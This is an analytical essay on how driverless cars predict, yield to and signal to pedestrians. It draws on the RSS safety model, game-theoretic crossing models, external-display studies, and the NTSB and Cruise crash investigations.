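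California has concentrated on enforcement. When police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, state law gave them no way to cite a car without a driver (Bindley, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, 2025). Since 1 July 2026, officers who see an apparent violation have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond (Covington, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*, 2026). The state's motor vehicle department can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed for public safety. A pedestrian can complain if a car fails to let them cross, but only an officer who saw it happen can issue the notice.

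### From rules to assumptions

Software cannot act on the word "careful" until somebody defines it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposes a definition in a model called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS). RSS limits what a car has to expect from other people and requires the car to be safe against everything within those limits. One of its rules is that right of way is given, not taken, so a car with priority must still brake if it can see that somebody else isn't going to yield.

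The best-known RSS formula gives the minimum gap behind another vehicle:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u the speed of the one in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond, and in that time it might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder. B is the hardest braking it has to expect from the car in front. If both are travelling at 30 miles per hour, with ρ at half a second, a at 2 metres per second squared, b at 4 and B at 8, the gap must be about 22 metres.

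If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops about two metres sooner. The car behind could hit it at 9 to 10 miles per hour, despite having kept the required distance. Under RSS, the car behind would not be responsible, because the other driver braked harder than the assumed maximum.

For a pedestrian, the corresponding assumption is how fast she might enter the road. Engineers choose this speed before the car is deployed, and it affects how far the car gives way to her. Suppose she is two metres from the car's path, and the car takes 0.2 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. If the engineers assume that she will move no faster than a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, the car can drive at up to 19 miles per hour and still stop before she reaches its path. If they assume that she might run at 3 metres per second, the limit falls to 7 miles per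 hour.

IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the assumptions that a safety model must cover. They include how fast other road users might travel, how hard they might brake and how sharply they might turn. The standard does not set the values, so a developer can follow it whether it assumes that pedestrians walk or that they might run.

Pedestrians also break traffic rules. In Wuhan in July 2024, a driverless car run by the Chinese company Baidu started moving when its light turned green and touched a person who was reportedly crossing against the signal, according to ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China*. Baidu said a hospital found no obvious external injuries. The car had priority, but people cross against red lights every day, so a careful driver checks that the crossing is clear before moving. A car's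 assumptions about people should match what they do, even when they break the rules.

### When nobody has priority

In a car park or a narrow lane, there may be no rule about who goes first. Game theorists model this situation as *chicken*, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. The table below lists the car's payoff first and the pedestrian's second.

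| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian goes |
|---|---|---|
| Car waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Car goes | 1, 0 | −99, −99 |

Suppose neither the car nor the pedestrian knows what the other will do, and both reason in the same way. If the pedestrian goes with probability q, the car's expected payoff from going is (1 − q) × 1 − 99q, or 1 − 100q. This equals the payoff from waiting, which is 0, when q is 0.01. The same calculation applies to the pedestrian. In the *mixed equilibrium*, where neither can do better by changing its odds of going, each therefore goes 1% of the time.

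Both players wait in 98.01% of rounds, exactly one goes in 1.98%, and they collide in 0.01%. If they play a round every second, a standoff lasts about 50 seconds on average, and one in 199 standoffs ends in a crash. Each player's expected payoff is zero, the same as if both had waited forever.

Now suppose they both know that pedestrians go first. She gets 1, the car gets 0, and nobody is hurt. Neither gains by breaking the rule, because the car would crash if it went and she would lose her turn if she waited. A rule that cars go first would produce the same total, so efficiency alone can't determine which rule is fairer. Either rule is much better than each guessing what the other will do. Without a rule, better inference wouldn't solve the problem, because what she intends depends on what she expects the car to do, and there may be no settled intention for the car to detect until one of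 them commits.

### Will people exploit cars that always stop?

Adam Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used a game of this kind to predict how driverless cars would change streets. A pedestrian who steps into the road today risks meeting a driver who is distracted, drunk or unwilling to stop. If cars reliably avoid collisions, pedestrians can cross without that risk. Millard-Ball thought this might make city neighbourhoods better for walking, but it would also slow the cars and make people less willing to use them. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled the same concern and suggested that cities might need new traffic rules.

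The argument depends on whether people can tell which cars will stop. Suppose human drivers fail to stop for 5% of the people who step out, and pedestrians can't tell human-driven cars from driverless ones. With the payoffs above, stepping out is worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 1%, which requires more than 80% of the cars to be driverless. But a robotaxi with sensors on its roof is easy to recognise, so people could start exploiting robotaxis long before most cars are driverless.

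*When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy, a model called *Sequential Chicken* that turns the single choice into a series. As Soni and Fox (2026) describe it in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, a car and a pedestrian approach the point where their paths cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to move one square (slow) or two (fast), and neither can stop completely. The model measures all outcomes in seconds, and the penalty for a collision is the amount of time a person would give up to avoid one.

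The software works backwards from the possible endings. Each earlier position has a two-by-two table like the one above, containing the values of the four positions that could come next. Solving that table gives the probability that each player slows down. The probability rises as the players get closer, and if only one slows, the other goes first. But there is always some chance that neither slows, so the pedestrian can never be sure that the car will give way. The car saves time overall by accepting a small risk of hitting someone.

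Soni and Fox tested the model with a real vehicle and 27 people, who each crossed in front of it 20 times. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, a person on board could cut the power at any moment, and participants had to step in every floor tile, which slowed them to less than a third of their usual pace. People became more likely to slow down as they approached the crossing point, as the model predicted, but within the last metre they yielded more often than predicted.

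The collision penalty that best fitted the participants' behaviour was only 3 seconds. Nobody would accept being hit by a car to save 3 seconds, and they knew the vehicle was slow and that someone would stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that the figure partly reflects the discomfort of a near miss. If so, a car might hold its place by coming uncomfortably close, without any real threat of collision. Pedestrians won 57% of the contests, but that doesn't show who would win on a street, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point after each crossing to keep the contests close.

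The safety rules unintentionally produced the most interesting result for Millard-Ball's argument. The person on board made three emergency stops in 540 crossings, and all the participants involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing whether the vehicle would stop and wouldn't have been so aggressive without the safeguard. Three stops is very few, but they show some people pushing harder when they know that the vehicle will stop.

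### Evidence from people on foot

In a study outside the laboratory, *The Formation of Trust in Autonomous Vehicles after Interacting with Robotaxis* (Chang, Yi and colleagues, 2025), 33 people each spent 20 minutes walking back and forth across a zebra crossing in a commercial robotaxi zone in China. The robotaxis consistently slowed or stopped for them. Afterwards, the participants trusted driverless cars more, which would be the first step towards exploiting the cars.

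People who admitted to careless or impolite habits as pedestrians also trusted the cars more. Chang and colleagues suggest that these people had learned from experience that the cars would compensate for their mistakes. Their statistical model provides little support for this, because the link between careless habits and trust was about as strong before people crossed as afterward. Careless walkers may have been more trusting to begin with. The study also didn't report whether people began stepping out sooner or in front of closer cars. Even if they did, this would hardly be exploitation, since they were on a zebra crossing, where cars are expected to stop.

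Other studies found that people were more cautious around driverless cars. In *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues disguised a driver as a car seat and sent the car past pedestrians on a real street. Pedestrians who thought the car was empty generally dealt with it smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk as they were about to cross. In *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025), 0.65% of participants chose to cross immediately in front of a driverless car that had no external display, and 41% waited for it to stop. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a virtual-reality experiment from Leeds in which people who believed a vehicle was automated were less likely to cross.

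This caution may fade. *Wait or cross?* also cites a survey of 589 people in China, in which those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross in front of them. If trust grows with experience, as it did for Chang and colleagues' participants, people in cities with many robotaxis may become bolder.

Reports of how pedestrians treat robotaxis are mostly anecdotal. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem*, an opinion piece, says that pedestrians in Phoenix are beginning to learn that robotaxis will yield even when they have the right of way, but its main example is imagined. Millard-Ball's prediction is plausible but largely untested, because none of these studies has measured how often people step out in front of robotaxis compared with ordinary cars, or whether the rate rises as people get used to a fleet.

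### Putting a weight on other people

Engineers can also make a car more considerate by changing what its planner tries to achieve. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social Behavior for Autonomous Vehicles*, borrowed a measure from psychology called *social value orientation*. It describes how much a person cares about someone else's reward with a single angle, φ (phi):

value = own reward × cos φ + other's reward × sin φ

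At 0° a driver cares only about their own reward, and at 90° only about the other person's. At 45° the driver weighs the two equally, and at a negative angle the driver gains from the other's loss. Schwarting and colleagues estimated this angle from how drivers moved, and found that including it reduced the error in predicting their paths by 25%. The same formula can set how generous a driverless car is.

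Suppose stopping for the woman delays the passenger by 5 seconds and saves the woman 20. The value of stopping is −5 cos φ + 20 sin φ, which is positive when φ is above 14°, so a mildly considerate car would stop. If stopping saved her only 2 seconds, φ would have to exceed 68°, so even a car that valued both people's time equally would drive on.

That is a sensible way to decide whether to be courteous, but not whether to respect a right of way. At a zebra crossing, the car must stop for her even if that saves her only 2 seconds. The formula also doesn't specify who chooses the angle. A robotaxi company has a reason to set it low, since its passengers pay for the ride and the woman doesn't.

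*Courteous Autonomous Cars* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that adds a penalty for making another driver worse off than they would have been otherwise. This requires a definition of "otherwise", and the paper considers three: the autonomous car isn't there, it does whatever would help the other driver most, or it carries on as before.

How much a car delays a pedestrian depends on what the planner compares it with. If a woman waits 6 seconds for the car to pass, it has delayed her by 6 seconds compared with an empty road, but not at all compared with a car that carried on as before. The planner could base the comparison on the law. At a zebra crossing, it could measure her delay against a car that stops for her, and away from crossings, against one that carries on.

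### How deferential are cars on the road?

In 2024, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at the Washington Post, tested whether approaching Waymos would stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. Each time, he took one step off the kerb and waited. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop For Pedestrians In Crosswalks?* quotes him as finding that about three in ten cars stopped in more than 20 attempts. He recorded more than a dozen failures to stop in one week.

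This evidence comes from one man at one crosswalk. If exactly 6 of 20 cars had stopped, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 12% to 54%. The road was also difficult. Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk* notes that it had a 35 mile-per-hour limit and that many human drivers in the video didn't stop either. But even 54% would be a poor rate where pedestrians have priority.

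Waymo said its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. It said a car might not stop if those in adjacent lanes weren't yielding. Not stopping may be safer in that case, because a stopped car can tempt a pedestrian into the next lane and hide them from drivers there. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher, argued that Waymos should stop conspicuously for anyone standing on the road in a marked crosswalk, which might encourage other drivers to stop too.

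Fowler's pause probably made the cars less likely to stop. Stepping out and waiting to see what the traffic does is prudent, but a system that uses forward movement to predict crossing may classify a person who does this as not crossing. Fowler found that he could make the cars stop by darting into the street, a dangerous act that California's code discourages. They often didn't stop when he waited cautiously, although the code protects that behaviour. His right of way shouldn't have depended on a forecast of whether he would cross. Waymo didn't admit to breaking any law, but it acknowledged that it could improve how its cars interact with pedestrians.

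A year later, Bindley reported that Waymo had been making its cars more "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. He also said that road rules can conflict. A driver shouldn't cross a double yellow line but also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and most people stuck behind a parked delivery truck would go round it. Another reason Waymo gives, in WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, is that assertive cars blend in and are more predictable.

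Pedestrians noticed the difference. One man told Bindley that a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past the front of it in a crosswalk. William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, saw one creep forward before a person had finished crossing. Both cars had given way, but they left less margin for someone who stumbled or turned back. These are individual sightings, and no published counts compare how often Waymos yielded before and after the change.

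Waymo's safety record doesn't fill that gap. *Automated vehicles* cites the company's figure of 92% fewer pedestrian injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's study covers driving up to the end of January 2025, before the changes that Bindley describes. Crash statistics also don't include a pedestrian who steps back onto the kerb because a car won't stop.

### Strict yielding or negotiated priority?

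Under strict yielding, a car gives way to anyone who may want to cross. One argument for this, as with planning for the worst case, is that a mistake would harm the pedestrian far more than a delay would harm the passenger. Another is that "pedestrians first" is a convention even a small child can learn, and it removes the guessing that makes the game of chicken so wasteful. If some people abuse it, they mostly delay others.

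Negotiated priority lets the car go first in some encounters, depending on how each side behaves. Its supporters can point out that strict yielding also delays bystanders, including everyone on the bus behind. If a robotaxi passes 40 people at the kerb on one trip and loses 5 seconds to each, the trip takes more than three minutes longer. In a busy enough place, a car that always yields may not move at all. Changing Lanes adds that slow robotaxis would lose passengers, and that streets would be less safe with fewer robotaxis.

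The delay is a real problem, but Sequential Chicken is a bad way to reduce it. Its threat works only on people who have noticed the car and can judge its speed. A toddler, a blind man or a woman looking at her phone cannot respond to the threat, yet they would face the same risk as someone trying to exploit the car. Driving uncomfortably close to people has the same drawback and leaves less room for error.

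A car can take its turn without threatening anyone. It should stop whenever a pedestrian has the right of way, whether or not it predicts that she will cross, and one foot on a marked crosswalk should be enough to make it stop. Elsewhere, it can hold a steady speed from far enough away for her to see that it isn't yielding, as long as it could still stop if she stepped out. Careful human drivers do much the same. Anyone willing to step out can still force the car to stop, which will delay the passenger by a few seconds each time.

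If that became common, cities could respond without making the cars more dangerous. Changing Lanes considers camera-issued fines, separate lanes for robotaxis and social disapproval, and prefers disapproval, perhaps reinforced by an alarm or a voice from the car's loudspeaker. Fines would require cameras to identify people on the street, and separate lanes would take years to build. An alarm would be cheap, but it would embarrass people who hadn't seen the car as well as those taking advantage of it. Where large crowds regularly block a street, a traffic light is better because it gives pedestrians and cars each a turn.

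## How can the system show bystanders what it will do?

A pedestrian decides whether to cross partly by guessing what the car will do, so a car whose movements are unclear makes the pedestrian harder to predict. Suppose everyone at a kerb will cross if they think the car is stopping, and will otherwise wait. If half of them recognise that it is stopping, the car's best forecast is a 50% chance that each person will cross. If 90% recognise it, the forecast rises to 90%, with no improvement in the car's sensors or prediction software.

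Unclear movement can also leave each side waiting for the other to signal, as may have happened when Fowler paused with one foot on the crosswalk. If a car had visibly slowed, he could have stepped forward and shown that he was crossing.

### How drivers and pedestrians communicate

Road-safety agencies often advise pedestrians to make eye contact with drivers. If people settle most encounters with glances and waves, a driverless car needs a replacement for those signals. *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2020) examined whether they do, using observations of 701 encounters at six sites in Leeds, Munich and Athens. One observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver. Drivers had priority everywhere except at a zebra crossing in Munich.

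No driver honked, two flashed their lights, and about 4% made a hand gesture. About 6% of the pedestrians gestured, although 89% looked towards the approaching vehicle. When the researchers questioned some of the pedestrians afterwards, about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver and had relied more on the vehicle's speed and distance.

The observations took place outside rush hour, mostly on roads with a 50 km/h limit, and people may gesture more where traffic is slower. The study also didn't measure eye contact, because a pilot showed that the observers couldn't tell for certain when it happened. However, 27% of the pedestrians they questioned said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross.

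Other experiments suggest that a driver's eyes matter in a narrow range of situations. *External human–machine interfaces* (De Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes a study in a car park where pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. It also cites an online experiment in which eye contact made no difference while the car was far away, but made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. The car is then slow enough not to be an obvious threat, but people may still doubt that it will stop.

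### Hiding the driver

Rothenbücher and colleagues studied how people cope without a driver to look at by hiding the driver in a "ghost driver" costume that looked like a car seat. The driver looked out through black fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The car had fake sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car." The researchers filmed 67 people meeting the car at a crosswalk and a traffic circle on Stanford's campus. They interviewed 30 of them, and 26 believed that the car was driving itself.

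Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of the car. Both encountered it on the second day, when the driver approached faster, stopped later and briefly started moving again just as people were about to cross. Some pedestrians hesitated or stopped partway. The two who avoided the car walked around it and looked for a driver who could explain what it was doing.

The study had no ordinary car for comparison, and people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually relaxed about self-driving cars. Several were excited and took photographs. But the hesitation when the car restarted suggests a problem for planners that make a car creep forward to test how a pedestrian will respond, because she may think the car is leaving.

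### Signalling by movement

A car can make a stop clearer by braking earlier. Hard braking from 30 miles per hour lasts just under 2 seconds, and until it begins, the car looks like one that isn't going to stop. Braking gently, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 45 metres instead of 13 but gives a pedestrian almost 7 seconds to notice.

The car can also stop short of the crossing, as human drivers sometimes do. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared to stop at the line, it will still be travelling at 14 miles per hour when it is 10 metres from the line. If it brakes at the same rate to stop 5 metres short, it will have slowed to 10 miles per hour by that point, and the gap it leaves will help to show that it is waiting for somebody.

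*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) gives a mathematical account of what makes a movement clear. *Predictable* motion is what an observer who already knows the robot's goal would expect. *Legible* motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. Motion can be predictable without being legible, because the most expected route often passes through places where the goal is ambiguous.

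The account is inverse planning with the roles reversed, since the person is now inferring the robot's goal. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model her inference with a formula that simplifies to:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × exp(−C − V(now)) / exp(−V(start))

C is the cost of the path so far, and V is the lowest cost of reaching the goal from a given point. The most predictable path has the lowest total cost. The planner finds a legible path by searching for one that gives the true goal a high probability as early as possible.

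Suppose a delivery robot is heading for one of two doors in a wall 4 metres ahead, one a metre to the left of the point straight in front of it and the other a metre to the right. A woman standing by the left-hand door wants to know whether to move. Suppose also that each metre of travel carries a penalty of 5 units, and that she initially thinks the two doors are equally likely. If the robot drives straight to the right-hand door, she will give that door a probability of 68% after the first metre. If it swings out to the right for the first metre before heading for the door, which adds only 10 centimetres to the trip, she will give it 85% at that point.

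Dragan and Srinivasa tested such paths on 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reaching for one of two objects. One group stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. They got more points for answering correctly sooner and none for a wrong answer. Scores were slightly higher for legible paths, averaging 6.75 points compared with 5.73 for predictable paths and 2.5 for random guessing.

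Exaggeration also stopped helping beyond a certain point. When a path differed too much from what people expected, they became less sure of the goal halfway through and more likely to think the dot was heading for neither object. A robot also can't exaggerate its usual movement clearly for people who don't know what that movement is. When the researchers asked five newcomers how they expected HERB to reach for a bottle, they got five different answers.

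Bystanders may not understand what a car's movements are meant to signal. De Winter and Dodou describe a study of 1,104 people who watched animations of a car shifting sideways in its lane to show that it would stop. A shift towards the pedestrian made people slightly more likely to expect a stop, but few understood it as a signal, and many thought the car was avoiding them or had a fault. Early braking is a better signal because people already know what it usually means, but it is still ambiguous because a car may also slow down as a precaution or to turn.

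### Lights, words and faces

An *external display*, often called an eHMI (external human–machine interface), uses lights, symbols or text to show people outside a vehicle what the vehicle is doing. By mid-2019, one review had counted 70 designs, including light strips, written messages, pictures projected onto the road, smiles and googly eyes. Some displays give the pedestrian an instruction ("Walk"), while others show what the car is doing ("Braking").

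A display can show what a car will do before the car's movement does. In a virtual-reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, described by de Winter and Dodou, people held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. The car began to brake 35 metres away, and its display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres. People felt safe sooner with a display than without one, and the benefit was greatest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car had slowed. Of the 28 participants, 23 ranked having no display as the worst option.

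In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) tested whether one light design on a car could serve different kinds of road user. Forty people in virtual reality took turns as a pedestrian, a cyclist and a driver. The car had a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed when it was giving way. In all three roles, people felt safer, trusted the car more and found the encounter less mentally demanding with the light than without it. The effects were similar when other people were standing nearby or crossing the participant's path. The car gave way in every encounter, so the results don't show what people would do if the light were wrong.

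*External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition* (2025) links the display to a forecast of the pedestrian's intentions. This could reduce irrelevant messages, but the display would repeat the forecast's mistakes. If the software wrongly predicted that a waiting woman didn't intend to cross, she might get no message when she most needed one. The paper also cites earlier research in which some pedestrians began looking at the windscreen when the car was about 25 metres away. At 30 miles per hour, they would have less than two seconds to read a message there, and they wouldn't notice a signal that appeared at 50 metres until the car had covered half that distance.

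Signals are even harder to get across on busy streets. In one trial in real traffic that de Winter and Dodou review, pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip, though most said they liked the idea. In another, pedestrians looked at the vehicle no more often when it had a display. A third put front brake lights on 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. In questionnaires, staff who met these vehicles reported more good experiences than bad, but their answers can't show whether they crossed more safely.

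Researchers have also used ghost drivers to test displays outside the laboratory. Vice reports that drivers for Ford and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute covered about 1,800 miles disguised as car seats to study reactions to light signals. In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested three displays on UK roads against having no display. The displays showed a human face, a simple picture of a car, and an abstract pattern loosely based on human features. The researchers filmed 520 people and collected 64 survey responses.

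The face and the car picture scored best for clarity, confidence and trust, and the abstract pattern scored worst. People liked the face most and looked at it longest, but many said they had still relied on the vehicle's movement to decide when to cross. The long looks may be a drawback, because a pedestrian studying a face on one car isn't checking the next lane.

### When people trust the display too much

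De Winter and Dodou also describe an experiment by Kaleefathullah and colleagues, in which people in virtual reality repeatedly met driverless cars with a light strip that showed when the car would stop. On the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the car didn't slow down. Many participants stepped into the road anyway, and some walked into the virtual car. They had learned from the earlier encounters to rely on the light.

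A display could give the same false message on a real street without an electrical fault. The car might fail to detect a woman at the kerb but turn on its display because it is going to stop for a man further along. The message is true for him, but the car will pass her before it stops.

Displays can also draw attention away from other traffic. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) put 45 people aged 20 to 28 in front of two lanes of slow virtual cars in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* Only the cars in one lane gave way. With no displays, people waited an average of 11.7 seconds before crossing. The table shows their average waits when one or both lanes had displays.

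| Cars with a display | Announces the car's action | Instructs the pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Near lane only | 8.9 seconds | 7.6 seconds |
| Far lane only | 9.5 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Both lanes | 15.0 seconds | 13.6 seconds |

People waited less when there was a display in the near lane, as its designers would hope. They also waited less when only the far lane had a display, which is worrying because that display gave no information about the cars they would meet first. Ye and colleagues counted people as misled if both their wait and their look at the dangerous lane were unusually short. This happened mainly when cars in the far lane signalled that they were giving way and cars in the near lane were not. Instructions misled people more often than announcements did.

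The longer waits when both lanes had displays are harder to interpret. Ye and colleagues attribute them to mental effort, and participants did rate these crossings as more demanding, but some of the extra time may have been sensible caution in the face of conflicting messages. Either way, the time saved with a single display in this experiment disappeared when the other lane had one too, and most tests of displays use one car and one pedestrian.

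### Several readers, and people who cannot see

Everyone in front of a car can read the word "Walk" on its bonnet, whereas a driver who waves can at least look at the person they mean. If the car displays the word for a woman at the kerb, a man on the other side of the road may read it too and step out in front of a van. The UK's Highway Code tells drivers not to invite people to cross by waving or using their lights or horn. Similarly, ISO 23049, published in 2018 by the International Organization for Standardization, advises against displays that give instructions.

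"Stopping" is a safer message for a car to display than "Walk" because it is true for anyone who reads it, although it doesn't show where the car will stop. In a virtual-reality test with one pedestrian, the message "I see you" let people stop gesturing sooner because they knew the car had detected them. It works less well in a group because, if two people are waiting and the car has detected only one, both may believe the message is for them.

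Written messages also exclude young children and people who don't know the language. A light avoids the language problem, but people have to learn what it means. A blind pedestrian can't see either signal, or see the car braking early. Colley and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people with impaired vision preferred clear speech to other signals. Like the word "Walk", speech reaches everyone nearby, so the safest wording would again describe what the car is doing. Other sounds can be as unclear as lights. Lee and colleagues mention a test in which people chose the same signal, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best one for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

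Some people, such as a woman looking at her phone, will miss any signal the car gives. The car therefore has to stay stopped until she has finished crossing, whether or not she has noticed the signal.

### Does a driverless car need a display?

Opponents of displays argue that displays would have little to replace, because drivers rarely signal and pedestrians manage by watching how vehicles move. De Winter and Dodou reply that people often misjudge that movement. In 36 of 56 European junction crashes, the pedestrian or cyclist involved had seen the vehicle but misread the situation. Some wrongly believed that the driver had noticed them. A display might have corrected some of these mistakes, but a car can't warn a cyclist that it has failed to detect her.

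People's wish for displays is also weaker evidence than it seems. Participants usually compare a car that has a display with an otherwise identical car that doesn't, and people naturally welcome extra information. A better comparison would be with a car that brakes earlier and stops further back, while taking a similar amount of time. None of the trials described here made that comparison.

Designers also haven't agreed on what a display should look like. ISO 23049 doesn't specify its appearance, except that it should be consistent with the vehicle's existing signals. Researchers often recommend cyan as a neutral colour, but some shades are easy to confuse with green. *From Passersby to Placemaking* (2026) describes a newer trend of turning the outsides of driverless vehicles into public displays. A pedestrian would then have to distinguish a safety message from whatever else the vehicle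 was showing.

De Clercq's participants gained most from a signal that came before the car braked, but a false signal is also most dangerous then, because pedestrians cannot yet check it against the car's braking. The early signal came 15 metres before braking began, or about 1.1 seconds at 30 miles per hour. Suppose that saving this time is worth 1 unit on the earlier scale, where a collision is a loss of 10,000, and that one false signal in ten leads to a collision. The early signal is worthwhile only if it is wrong less than once in 1,000 times.

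A car should therefore signal mainly by braking early and stopping short, because those movements are part of stopping and give it more room if something goes wrong. A light can help by confirming the stop, as long as it comes on only after braking has begun and announces what the car is doing without telling anyone to walk. Delaying the light loses some of the time that De Clercq's participants saved, but it lets pedestrians compare the light with the car's movement before they step out.

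## What do crashes and near misses on the road show?

A driverless car can harm a pedestrian because it perceives her wrongly, predicts her behavior wrongly, or responds badly to a correct prediction. Crash investigations are good evidence of which happens in practice, because investigators can examine what the software recorded about a person from moment to moment. In the best-documented cases, the decisive mistake was never a misread glance or posture, cues that many classifiers use to predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

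### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A test car from Uber's self-driving unit hit her at 39 miles per hour and killed her. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to take over in an emergency.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to reconstruct the last seconds before the collision. The table follows the timeline in the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

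| Seconds before impact | Label the software gave her | Where it predicted she would go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
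| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in plenty of time, but the software predicted her path from the label it had given her. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the software also discarded her earlier positions, which left it with only one position when even a constant-velocity forecast needs two.

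The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even if it had, it might not have predicted that she would cross. It assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could predict a crossing from someone's speed and direction, but only while it kept labelling that person a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for jaywalkers.

When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. False alarms are a problem where few people cross, but Uber was relying on the operator to handle emergencies, and the car didn't alert her when the delay began. Avoiding the pedestrian already required harder braking than Uber permitted, and the system was designed not to brake fully just to make a collision less severe.

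The recorded speeds show roughly how much each mistake mattered. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 48 metres away and could have stopped in about 42, even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake. A correct forecast at that point would have prevented the collision. At 1.2 seconds, the car was 22 metres away, too close to stop within those limits. If the maximum braking Uber allowed had taken full effect at once, the car would have hit her at about 18 miles per hour instead of 39.

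The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the last six seconds. The agency also blamed Uber's poor safety culture, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, which drugs may have influenced. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking. Treating the operator's inattention as the main cause makes sense for a test car, but a robotaxi has no operator to catch the same errors.

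Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's tracking history when the label changes, and brakes fully even if that can only reduce the force of a crash. Fortune (2019) reports that, according to Uber, the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This estimate is plausible because something that has been moving steadily across a road will probably keep going, and the software can predict that without identifying the object.

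### A pedestrian under the car

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, the software in a Cruise robotaxi recognised the pedestrian and had been tracking her for more than half a minute. Cruise, then owned by General Motors, commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the evidence from both into a single timeline.

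The woman entered a crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal, just after the Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan beside it had set off on green. The Cruise software predicted that she would be out of the car's lane before it arrived. The car sped up from about 5 to 13 miles per hour while she was still crossing that lane, and she left it in time. She then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way, and the Nissan hit her at about 22 miles per hour.

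The software correctly predicted whether she would leave the Cruise car's lane, but it should also have predicted whether she could finish crossing. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, it had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they would collide. A person stuck between two streams of traffic may also turn round and run back, which would have put her in front of the Cruise car even if the Nissan hadn't hit her.

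The first collision left the pedestrian in the Cruise car's lane. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently, and the car had held its speed and then accelerated slightly. When the Nissan hit her, the Cruise car was about 23 metres from where it later hit her. Hard braking from just under 18 miles per hour would have stopped it in less than five metres.

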